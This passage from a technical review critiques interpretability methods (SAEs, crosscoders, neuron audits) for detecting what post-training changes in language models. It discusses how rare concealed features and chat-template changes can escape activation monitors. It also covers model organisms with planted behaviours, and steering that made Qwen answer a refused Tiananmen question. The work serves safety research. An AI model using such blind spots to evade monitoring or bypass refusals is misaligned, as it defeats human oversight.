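where MSE is the mean squared error. A value below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The second, the intersection ratio, compares the sets of latents that are active in the two models:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

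The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the intersection ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, the two share about 67 of them at an intersection ratio of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which existing features activate and does not create new ones.

The explained ratio is weaker support for this than it looks, because a ratio below 1 largely follows from decent reconstruction and the way the tokens were chosen. If two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 times their squared length. The distance is even larger on the selected tokens, so any SAE whose squared error is a tenth of the squared length will score 0.5 or less.

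A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 also means that the remaining squared error is 30 to 70 per cent of the squared size of the change that fine-tuning made. Some of that error would occur in the base model too, but it is large enough that it could easily include a direction missing from the base dictionary.

### Refusal as a test case

Galichin and colleagues studied refusal, a behaviour that post-training clearly adds, in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as its average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. They then listed the base-SAE latents that were more active on harmful requests, making one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's. They tried to rebuild the refusal direction from the top latents on each list.

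With 64 latents each, the chat model's list reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the base model's list reached 0.34. Only 5 latents were on both lists. Researchers who picked the 64 latents that best marked harmful requests in the base model, then monitored them in the chat model, would have been monitoring 59 latents that were not on the chat model's list. Every latent on the chat model's list was already in the base dictionary, so they could have fixed this by selecting latents again, without training a new SAE.

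In steering tests on the chat model, the direction built from the chat list affected refusal of harmful requests about as strongly as the full refusal direction did, and it induced refusals on about half of the harmless prompts. The direction built from the base list affected refusal of harmful requests much less and induced refusals on under 5 per cent of the harmless prompts. The chat list therefore contains something that mediates refusal, though the tests don't establish that it contains everything that does.

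The latents miss most of the refusal direction. With 64 latents, the normalised error was 0.738, which follows from the cosine of 0.51 (1 − 0.51² ≈ 0.74), so they captured 26 per cent of the direction's squared length. This is well above chance, since Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 entries and 64 random directions would capture about 3 per cent. But if refusal were an old feature that had simply started to fire in new contexts, a handful of latents should capture most of the direction. The best eight reached a cosine of only 0.30, and the cosine was still rising at 64.

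The other 74 per cent could be spread over many more existing latents. The SAE might have divided up the activations badly, so that no small group of its latents matches what the model uses. Or fine-tuning might have formed a direction that isn't in the dictionary. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. With 65,536 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, some combination of latents will almost certainly reproduce any direction, including a new one, so only a reconstruction from a few latents is evidence of reuse.

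The comparison between the lists is also partly circular. The refusal direction is a difference between averages of chat activations, and the chat list comes from the same kind of difference on the same model, so the comparison favored the chat list. The base model also received prompts in a plainer format because it has no chat template, so part of the mismatch between the lists could come from formatting.

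The results support the weaker conclusion that Galichin and colleagues state in places, that drift contributes significantly to refusal. The results don't justify the stronger claim in the abstract, that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts "rather than learning new ones". Whether that claim is true also depends on what counts as new. If fine-tuning combines dozens of old latents into one direction that later layers use as a unit, that direction would be a feature of the model under the Apollo Research essay's distinction, even though each latent is old.

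### Why a good average can hide a rare feature

Refusal is an easy case because researchers can prompt for it at will, whereas a concealed tendency might be active on very few tokens. Suppose a feature is present on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 10 per cent of the variance there. A dictionary that misses it completely raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about one part in a million. The FVU differences in the transfer experiments are thousands of times larger than this, so a dictionary can transfer well on average and still lose such a feature completely.

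The SAE's own training neglects rare features for the same reason. Training lowers the average error, and a latent for a rare feature does little to reduce that average. The recipe used by Galichin and colleagues adds another obstacle, because it treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens and applies an extra loss intended to make dead latents active again. A feature found on one token in 100 million would appear about 20 times in the base SAE's training data and about 5 times in the chat SAE's. A latent that had begun to represent it would usually count as dead before the next example.

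Researchers are more likely to find a feature if they collect activations from situations where it should appear. But they have to guess in advance what they are looking for, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

### Similar activations, different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports results that seem to show an SAE transferring poorly to fine-tuned models. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on logical inference, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests and tool calling. He calls the original the base model, although it is already post-trained. Throughout training, he compared each copy with the original using both the raw activations and the latents of an SAE trained on the original. The table gives the final cosine similarities at layer 22 of 26, using the largest of three dictionaries.

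| Further training | Examples | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest figure.) Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a large change in meaning.

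A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. If the two activations are equally long, the difference between them is 28 per cent as long as either one, so they are less stable than a cosine of 0.96 makes them sound.

Much of the gap could also come from arithmetic. Activations often share a large component that has little to do with the particular input, and this raises the cosine between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but they are at right angles once the common 10 is removed. The SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding, which may remove most of the shared component.

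The other cause is the cut-off that makes an SAE sparse. Take the toy SAE from earlier, which keeps the two highest scores, and suppose that the first three latents score 1, 3 and 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.9, 3 and 1 afterwards. The activation has barely moved, with a cosine of 0.999 to the original, but the SAE now keeps latents 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. The cosine between the two sets of latents is 0.9, and the intersection ratio is only one third. Chopra's SAEs use a separate threshold for each latent, which can have the same effect. The low intersection ratios in Galichin and colleagues' work therefore need a baseline, such as how much the active latents differ between two equally divergent activations from a single model.

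A fall in latent similarity is poor evidence of how much the model's computations have changed. But it matters to anyone running a monitor on SAE latents, whatever its cause, because the monitor takes those latents as input.

Chopra then examines which latents changed. He finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts the original activations along them, and records which latents switch on or off. A language model sorts the affected latents into categories using their published descriptions. After training on logical inference, 40 per cent of the affected latents at layer 22 (four of ten) had to do with computer code. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features, but the percentage is based on only ten latents.

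He also reports that refusal training acts mainly on early layers, based on 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method collects the ten most frequently flipped latents for each unusual direction of change, so these totals reflect the three such directions it flagged at layer 7 and the one at layer 22. The evidence is therefore three directions against one in a single small model, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

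### Separating the tool from the training

When an SAE fails to show a feature in a post-trained model, post-training may not be the cause. The Mistral SAE in the course project explained only 68 per cent of the variance in the base model it was trained on, and 58 per cent after the mathematics fine-tune. Because an SAE can miss about a third of the variance even before fine-tuning, a researcher who can't find a feature afterwards must first check that the SAE could detect it in the base model.

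The SAE's training data also affects what it finds. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an SAE trained on a base model could approximate the refusal direction if it was trained on chat text. The base model's activations evidently contained the features needed for this, but an SAE trained on other text may not find them. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need to use the same text for both models.

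Chance also affects which latents an SAE learns, because training begins from random weights. Two runs on the same activations can produce noticeably different dictionaries. If researchers train one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, some latents will lack a counterpart even if the two models are identical. Training a second SAE on the base model with a different random seed would show how many mismatches to expect from chance alone. Researchers can avoid these mismatches by applying one fixed dictionary to both models, as Galichin and colleagues and Chopra do, or by training a single dictionary on both. But a fixed dictionary still depends on its random seed, and another seed might have given a different list of 64 refusal latents.

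SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, can get aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. This may be because text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network largely preserves. Some latents in trained models clearly do reflect learned computation, but the aggregate scores don't show which. This raises a more basic doubt about transfer, because the base and chat versions of a model process the same words, and latents that mainly track those words should survive fine-tuning easily. High average transfer may be due in large part to these latents and reveal little about the ones that track what the model does with the words.

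### Reading neurons without an SAE

Most of these difficulties would disappear if researchers didn't need an SAE. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they may not need one. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the view he now rejects, that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. These neurons are the hidden units of each layer's MLP, which processes each token position separately.

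The standard explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to the two. He proposes that neurons usually start by detecting one concept and then come to detect related ones. One language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

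Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B covered neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's range. According to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata had interpreted 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

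The sample is large enough, since random error on 70 per cent of 500 neurons is about four points either way. The problem is how the essay defines a single-meaning neuron. As thezvi notes, a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, since the models and the standards both changed. Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still have more than one meaning. Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one, who posts as roon, suggested that people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history.

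*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports two more sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because someone can label a neuron correctly without knowing how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer.

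Other research gives the idea some independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, so tracing a computation through neurons need not involve more units. Those neurons could still be hard to describe. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that divides a single neuron's activity into several meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions. Whether this contradicts Cammarata depends on whether such meanings count as unrelated jobs or as offshoots of one job, and Nanda's complaint about the definition applies to that question.

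*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, appeared in November. It argues that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. One way it tests written descriptions is by checking how well they predict when a neuron will fire, which is a firmer standard than whether a label sounds plausible. It also includes random directions as a baseline, a control that is needed given the random-network results. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An audit that records only each neuron's main function could easily miss the rare modes that a safety researcher would most want to know about.

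Neurons have advantages over SAE latents for comparing a model before and after post-training. They don't require a trained dictionary, so there is no random seed to vary and no reconstruction error. Fine-tuning also normally keeps the network's layout, so researchers can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. They would still have to check that the neuron's old description fits, because fine-tuning can change when a neuron fires, just as it can for an SAE latent.

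Being able to read neurons also doesn't settle how much weight a negative finding deserves. Even by the newer estimate, around 92,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons lack a single main meaning. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda worries about completeness, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might take part in something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, so the map gets easier to complete as it fills in, and that mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for "deception" directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, which fairly describes this part of it.

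## Training one dictionary on both models

An SAE trained on either the base model or the post-trained model has no latents for features that exist only in the other. Comparing two separately trained SAEs doesn't reliably show what post-training changed, because some latents would lack a counterpart by chance. Researchers can instead train a crosscoder on both models' activations together, which gives each latent a direction in each model.

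### How a crosscoder sorts features

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. The most detailed account of how they work, and fail, on a base model and its chat version comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes the two activations at one layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes a single activation for each latent $j$:

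$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

The vectors $e_j$ belong to the encoder, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared $f_j$:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j \, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

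Training lowers the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty with weight $\mu$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\| + \mu \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the activations. It includes the decoder norms because training could otherwise shrink every $f_j$ and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate.

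If only the base model has a feature, a chat decoder vector for it adds to the penalty and does nothing for the reconstruction, so training should drive that vector to zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors should therefore show which model has the feature. Minder and colleagues put them on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

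A latent counts as base-only if it scores below 0.1, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if above 0.9.

| Base norm | Chat norm | $\Delta$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Base-only |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | Chat-only |

A latent counts as base-only if its chat norm is at most a fifth of its base norm. A latent whose chat norm is half its base norm falls between the classes, so a count of base-only latents leaves out features that post-training only partly removed.

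### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and chat transcripts. It had 3,176 chat-only latents, but relatively few were interpretable. The team traced this to the L1 penalty, which can, in two ways, make a shared concept look chat-only.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the latent's activation at 1, use squared errors and set the penalty weight to 0.8. Training then chooses the chat norm $c$ and the base norm $b$ that minimise

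$$(1 - c)^2 + 0.8c \qquad\qquad (0.4 - b)^2 + 0.8b$$

The solution is $c = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. The latent therefore gets a $\Delta$ of 1, the most extreme chat-only score, although the concept is 40 per cent as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Without the penalty, the norms would be 1 and 0.4, and the score would be 0.8.

Adding the two decoder norms separately in the penalty makes training more likely to cut the shorter one to zero. With norms of 1 and 0.1, that cut lowers the penalty by 0.1. If researchers instead joined the two decoder vectors end to end and penalised the length of the result, the same cut would lower the penalty by only 0.005. The separate norms were supposed to help the crosscoder find features exclusive to one model, but Minder and colleagues conclude that they don't help it find better ones.

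In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1 and an activation of 2. The penalty for a single shared latent is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is no lower for the shared latent.

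Decoupling becomes more likely if the models use the concept in partly different contexts. An accurate dictionary would then need three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's own contexts. Two latents, each exclusive to one model, give the same loss and use one fewer latent. A researcher who found the base-only latent might conclude that post-training had removed a concept that the chat model still uses.

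To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple $\beta$ of its chat direction that best fits some target $y$ across many tokens:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i) \, (d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

One target is the reconstruction error with latent $j$ left out. Suppose the direction has length 1, the latent's activations on two tokens are 2 and 1, and the base model's errors along this direction are 0.8 and 0.4. Then $\beta$ for the base model is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / (2² + 1²) = 0.4. The chat model's errors are 2 and 1, because nothing else reconstructs the concept, so its $\beta$ is 1. The ratio, 0.4, means that the base model has the concept at 40 per cent of its strength in the chat model, but the crosscoder did not capture it in the base model.

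The other target is the base model's reconstruction. If the latent's direction fits it well, other latents are already rebuilding the concept there, which points to decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 latents failed these criteria, with error ratios of up to about 0.5. The team found similar problems in Llama 3 models and in a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently.

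To fix this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. They kept an average of 100 latents per token. BatchTopK doesn't penalise decoder norms, so nothing pushes short decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a split pair takes up two of the available places instead of the one a shared latent needs. The new crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and most of them passed the test.

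### What chat training added

Many of the 134 latents correspond to things an assistant has to recognise. Several concern refusal, including one that fires on requests for dangerous instructions, one on stereotypes about groups of people, and one after the model has refused. Others respond to false claims by the user, jokes, requests to paraphrase, and the length of answer the user wants. One fires when the model lacks the information it needs, such as when a user asks for the current gold price, but not when a user asks what determines that price.

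Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of the refusal latents while asking it how to make cheese. The latent for dangerous requests made the model say it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home. The latent for stereotypes, at five times its usual maximum, made it warn about stereotypes, but in both cases the model still went on to talk about cheese.

In a broader causal test, they added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. For a fair comparison with the L1 crosscoder, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that scored highest on $\Delta$. On the first few tokens of the response, the top half of these latents closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better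 than the top half, so the ranking was useless.

Two-fifths of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the marker tokens of the chat template. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the top half of the latents. The base model wasn't trained to use these markers, so some of the difference between the models may reflect its unfamiliarity with the format. An activation monitor that reads only ordinary words could miss much of what chat training changed.

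### Base-only latents

A list of latents whose direction is present in the base model but absent from the chat model would be the most direct evidence of what post-training removed. Minder and colleagues counted these base-only latents but focused on the chat-only ones, and they acknowledge leaving the base-only set largely unexplored.

| Crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B | Latents | Base-only | Shared | Chat-only |
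|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |
| Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 62,373 | 134 |
| Kissane and colleagues, L1 | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |

The two larger crosscoders were trained on the same layer of the same models, yet one has almost 300 times as many base-only latents as the other. Much of the larger count is probably an artefact of the L1 penalty. The penalty applies equally to both models, so it can shrink a chat decoder vector to zero even when post-training has only weakened a concept.

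Minder and colleagues also found some direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 pairs of latents from the L1 crosscoder, a base-only latent and a chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If each pair involves a different base-only latent, the pairs include nearly 8 per cent of the 1,437 base-only latents. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. Post-training seems to have kept these concepts but changed when they activate, which is feature drift rather than loss.

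The count of five could be too low, because BatchTopK ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, ranks above an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own quota of active latents. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

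So neither count is a good estimate of how many features post-training removed. The paper names more than a dozen chat-specific concepts but includes no description of what the base-only latents represent. The team has published the texts that most strongly activate every latent, so anyone could look up the five.

Latent scaling and the causal test would work just as well on base-only latents with the two models swapped. Researchers could add the base-only latents to the chat model's activations, run the result through the base model's later layers, and measure how much closer the predictions came to the base model's. They could also steer the chat model with a base-only latent to see if a lost behaviour returned. None of the crosscoder papers discussed here reports such an experiment. The papers are mostly about what fine-tuning introduces, and chat-only latents are the natural place to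 look for that.

Some shared latents had different directions in the base and chat models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90 per cent of shared latents had base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61 per cent did. The other 39 per cent look like candidates for re-encoding, since the concept is present in both models but a probe trained on the base model would be off by at least 26 degrees in the chat model. The disagreement between the two crosscoders suggests that part of the difference in direction comes from how each one fits its decoders. Sorting latents only by norm misses these differences.

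### Reserving latents for one model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) addresses the standard objective's bias towards shared latents. A shared latent lowers the reconstruction error in both models at once, so it is usually a better use of limited capacity than an exclusive one. This bias therefore hides real exclusive latents, whereas the L1 penalty creates false ones.

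Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents ($I_A$, $I_B$ and $I_S$). Each model's reconstruction can use only its own latents and the shared ones:

$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i \, d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i \, d_i^B$$

(The formulas omit the offsets.) The latents in $I_A$ receive no training signal from model B's errors, so training doesn't push them to become shared. By contrast, when Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B using a standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Llama still had Qwen vectors about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors, on average.

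The design was tested on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some matching shared concepts and others matching no concept. Every design learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, though the delay was shorter with dedicated latents.

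In real models, one of Qwen's dedicated latents controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering against it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it had refused. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS-20B, when compared with another model, had a copyright-refusal latent that the researchers hadn't expected. Most of the dedicated latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for initial screening. Some findings also varied with the random seed.

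An exclusive latent doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama presumably knows about the party's positions, but it has no matching direction for them. Similarly, the chat model might represent the information in a base-only latent in another form. Researchers also can't use this design to measure how many features a model lost, because they choose the number of exclusive latents themselves. The design may not suit comparisons between base models and their fine-tuned versions, which matter most here. In preliminary tests on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into difficulties that they have not yet explained.

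### Training on the difference

When two models are very similar, another option is to subtract one activation from the other and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

$$\delta = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$$

A feature that is identical in both models cancels out when the base model's activations are subtracted from the chat model's, so it doesn't take up dictionary capacity needed for the differences. A change in a feature's strength still shows up. If a feature with direction $d$ goes from 3 in the base model to 1 in the chat model, the difference is $-2d$. A crosscoder might count this feature as shared or put it in none of the three classes.

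Subtraction also discards information. A difference of $-2d$ could mean that the chat model lost a feature pointing along $d$, weakened it, or gained a new one pointing the opposite way. Researchers have to check the original activations to find out which.

The Delta-Crosscoder combines subtraction with a joint dictionary. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March, designed it for narrow fine-tuning, which can change behaviour a great deal while changing activations only slightly. The ordinary loss gives little reward for modelling such a small change. They therefore reserve 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared latents and require the rest, the set $N$, to predict the difference between the two models:

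$$L_\delta = \left\|(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. Training adds this term to the usual loss with a small weight. The choice of text also helps bring out differences between the models. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all of the answers. This makes the training text more likely to include things that only one of the models would write.

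The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. In each one, they examined the three latents with the highest relative decoder norm. Steering with at least one of these influenced the planted behaviour in all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five (the paper gives both figures). For a model trained on false baking advice, steering with the latent could even make the original model agree that cakes should go into a 450°F oven. The paper calls the other methods' failures false positives, though finding nothing is a false negative.

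To check for spurious findings, Kassem and colleagues applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent in $N$ scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that its two decoder vectors have equal length. But identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference to explain. A model fine-tuned on harmless text would be a more demanding control.

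The scores for real fine-tuning are surprisingly close to these. In a test without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent scored 52.5, evidently a percentage, which Kassem and colleagues describe as comparable to their main results. One of its two decoder vectors was only about 10 per cent longer than the other, so Minder and colleagues would have called the latent shared. The directions of the decoder vectors are a better sign of change. The cosines between the two models' vectors centred on about 0.2, so the typical latent pointed in very different directions in the two models.

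Kassem and colleagues also looked only for what fine-tuning had added, and took latents from one end of the ranking. As printed, their formula would make these latents specific to the original model, but this appears to be a misprint, because steering with them produced the fine-tuned behaviour. They did not examine the other end, where features lost in fine-tuning should be.

### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

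In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues come closest to asking which kind of post-training preserves more of the base model. They trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model and the other by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already post-trained.

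For each tuned version, they trained a crosscoder on that version and the starting model, then computed the tuned model's share of the sum of the two decoder norms for each feature. A share near 0 means the feature was found only in the starting model, and a share near 1 means only in the tuned one. Most features had shares close to 0.5 under both kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features with shares above 0.8 and a noticeable group near 0. Reinforcement learning produced few features near either end, so by this measure it preserved more of the starting model's features.

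The lost features are again neglected. Shi and colleagues plot the distributions but don't count the features near 0, describe them or test them causally. Their crosscoders also use an L1-type penalty, and they report no check like latent scaling, so some features that fine-tuning appears to have removed may only be weaker or split between latents. The ranking of the two methods is more believable than the claim that fine-tuning discarded a considerable part of the base model's features, because a method that alters activations less should also produce fewer artefacts.

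Shi and colleagues attribute the differences solely to the kind of training, but other factors may have contributed to the ranking. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 50 times as high as for reinforcement learning (0.00005 against 0.000001). The fine-tuned models were also trained on another model's text, while the reinforcement-learning models were trained on their own. The reinforcement learning was also very limited by the standards of current production models, with only one pass over 47,000 problems.

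Some scores on other tasks fit the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6 per cent before training, 30.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 76.1 after reinforcement learning. Restoring the apparently lost features and rerunning the test would help show whether the fine-tuned model lost features it needed or only stopped using them.

Shi and colleagues ran a causal test on features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the trained model across five tasks. Amplifying these features in the base model corrected between 12.5 and 56 per cent of its wrong answers to these questions, depending on the model and the task. They infer that the base model already had the knowledge. But random guessing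 on four-option questions would correct about 25 per cent of wrong answers, so only the larger gains are informative. Amplifying randomly chosen features would give a better baseline.

They also trained a crosscoder on all three models at once, which could identify individual features lost in post-training. For each latent, it gives each model's share of the total decoder norm. If the norms are 1 in the base model, 0.1 after fine-tuning and 0.9 after reinforcement learning, the shares are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. These shares would indicate a latent that fine-tuning had nearly removed and reinforcement learning had kept. The paper doesn't list any such latents, but the published code should let others look for them.

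### What a joint dictionary misses

A crosscoder can only sort the features it has learned. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 per cent of the variance in the base model and 87 per cent in the chat model, so it could not classify a feature in the remainder as base-only, chat-only or shared. The remainder also affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's leftover error and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over full responses, this came slightly closer to the chat model's predictions than swapping in everything the dictionary had captured. The dictionary was far better on the first few tokens of a response.

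Jiralerspong and Bricken found another sign of incompleteness. They derived directions for sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination in Llama without a crosscoder, then compared them with all 131,072 latents in their dictionary. The highest cosine similarity was only 0.38. A weighted average of several latents still transferred the sycophancy direction to Qwen, so the dictionary contained at least some of the information, but someone reading the latents one by one could easily have missed it.

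All these crosscoders also read a single layer near the middle of the model. A feature that seems to have disappeared there could still be present in an earlier or later layer.

The most basic limitation of a crosscoder is that it doesn't show how the model uses its features. Minder and colleagues say that theirs can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now activates in different contexts. A crosscoder helps even less when post-training changes only the later layers, as in the toy model with the zeroed output weight. It would give the suppressed feature a $\Delta$ of 0.5 and correctly class it as shared, but a researcher might conclude that post-training hadn't affected it. To find such a change, researchers would have to feed the same activation into the later layers of both models, remove the feature, and compare how much each output changes.

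## Tests on models with deliberately planted changes

The Gemma crosscoders disagreed widely about how many latents were base-only, and researchers can't check which count is right because ordinary post-training leaves no record of which features it changed. For the same reason, when a tool finds nothing, they can't tell whether it missed something. They can tell with a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately given a known property. They give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the property is and count how often the investigator finds it. This estimates the hit rate, which was assumed in the earlier calculation about silent detectors.

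### Reading a narrow fine-tune from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking a cake. Six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice, six gave hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

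The team ran each organism and its original on the same 10,000 snippets of web text, which had nothing to do with the planted property. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations:

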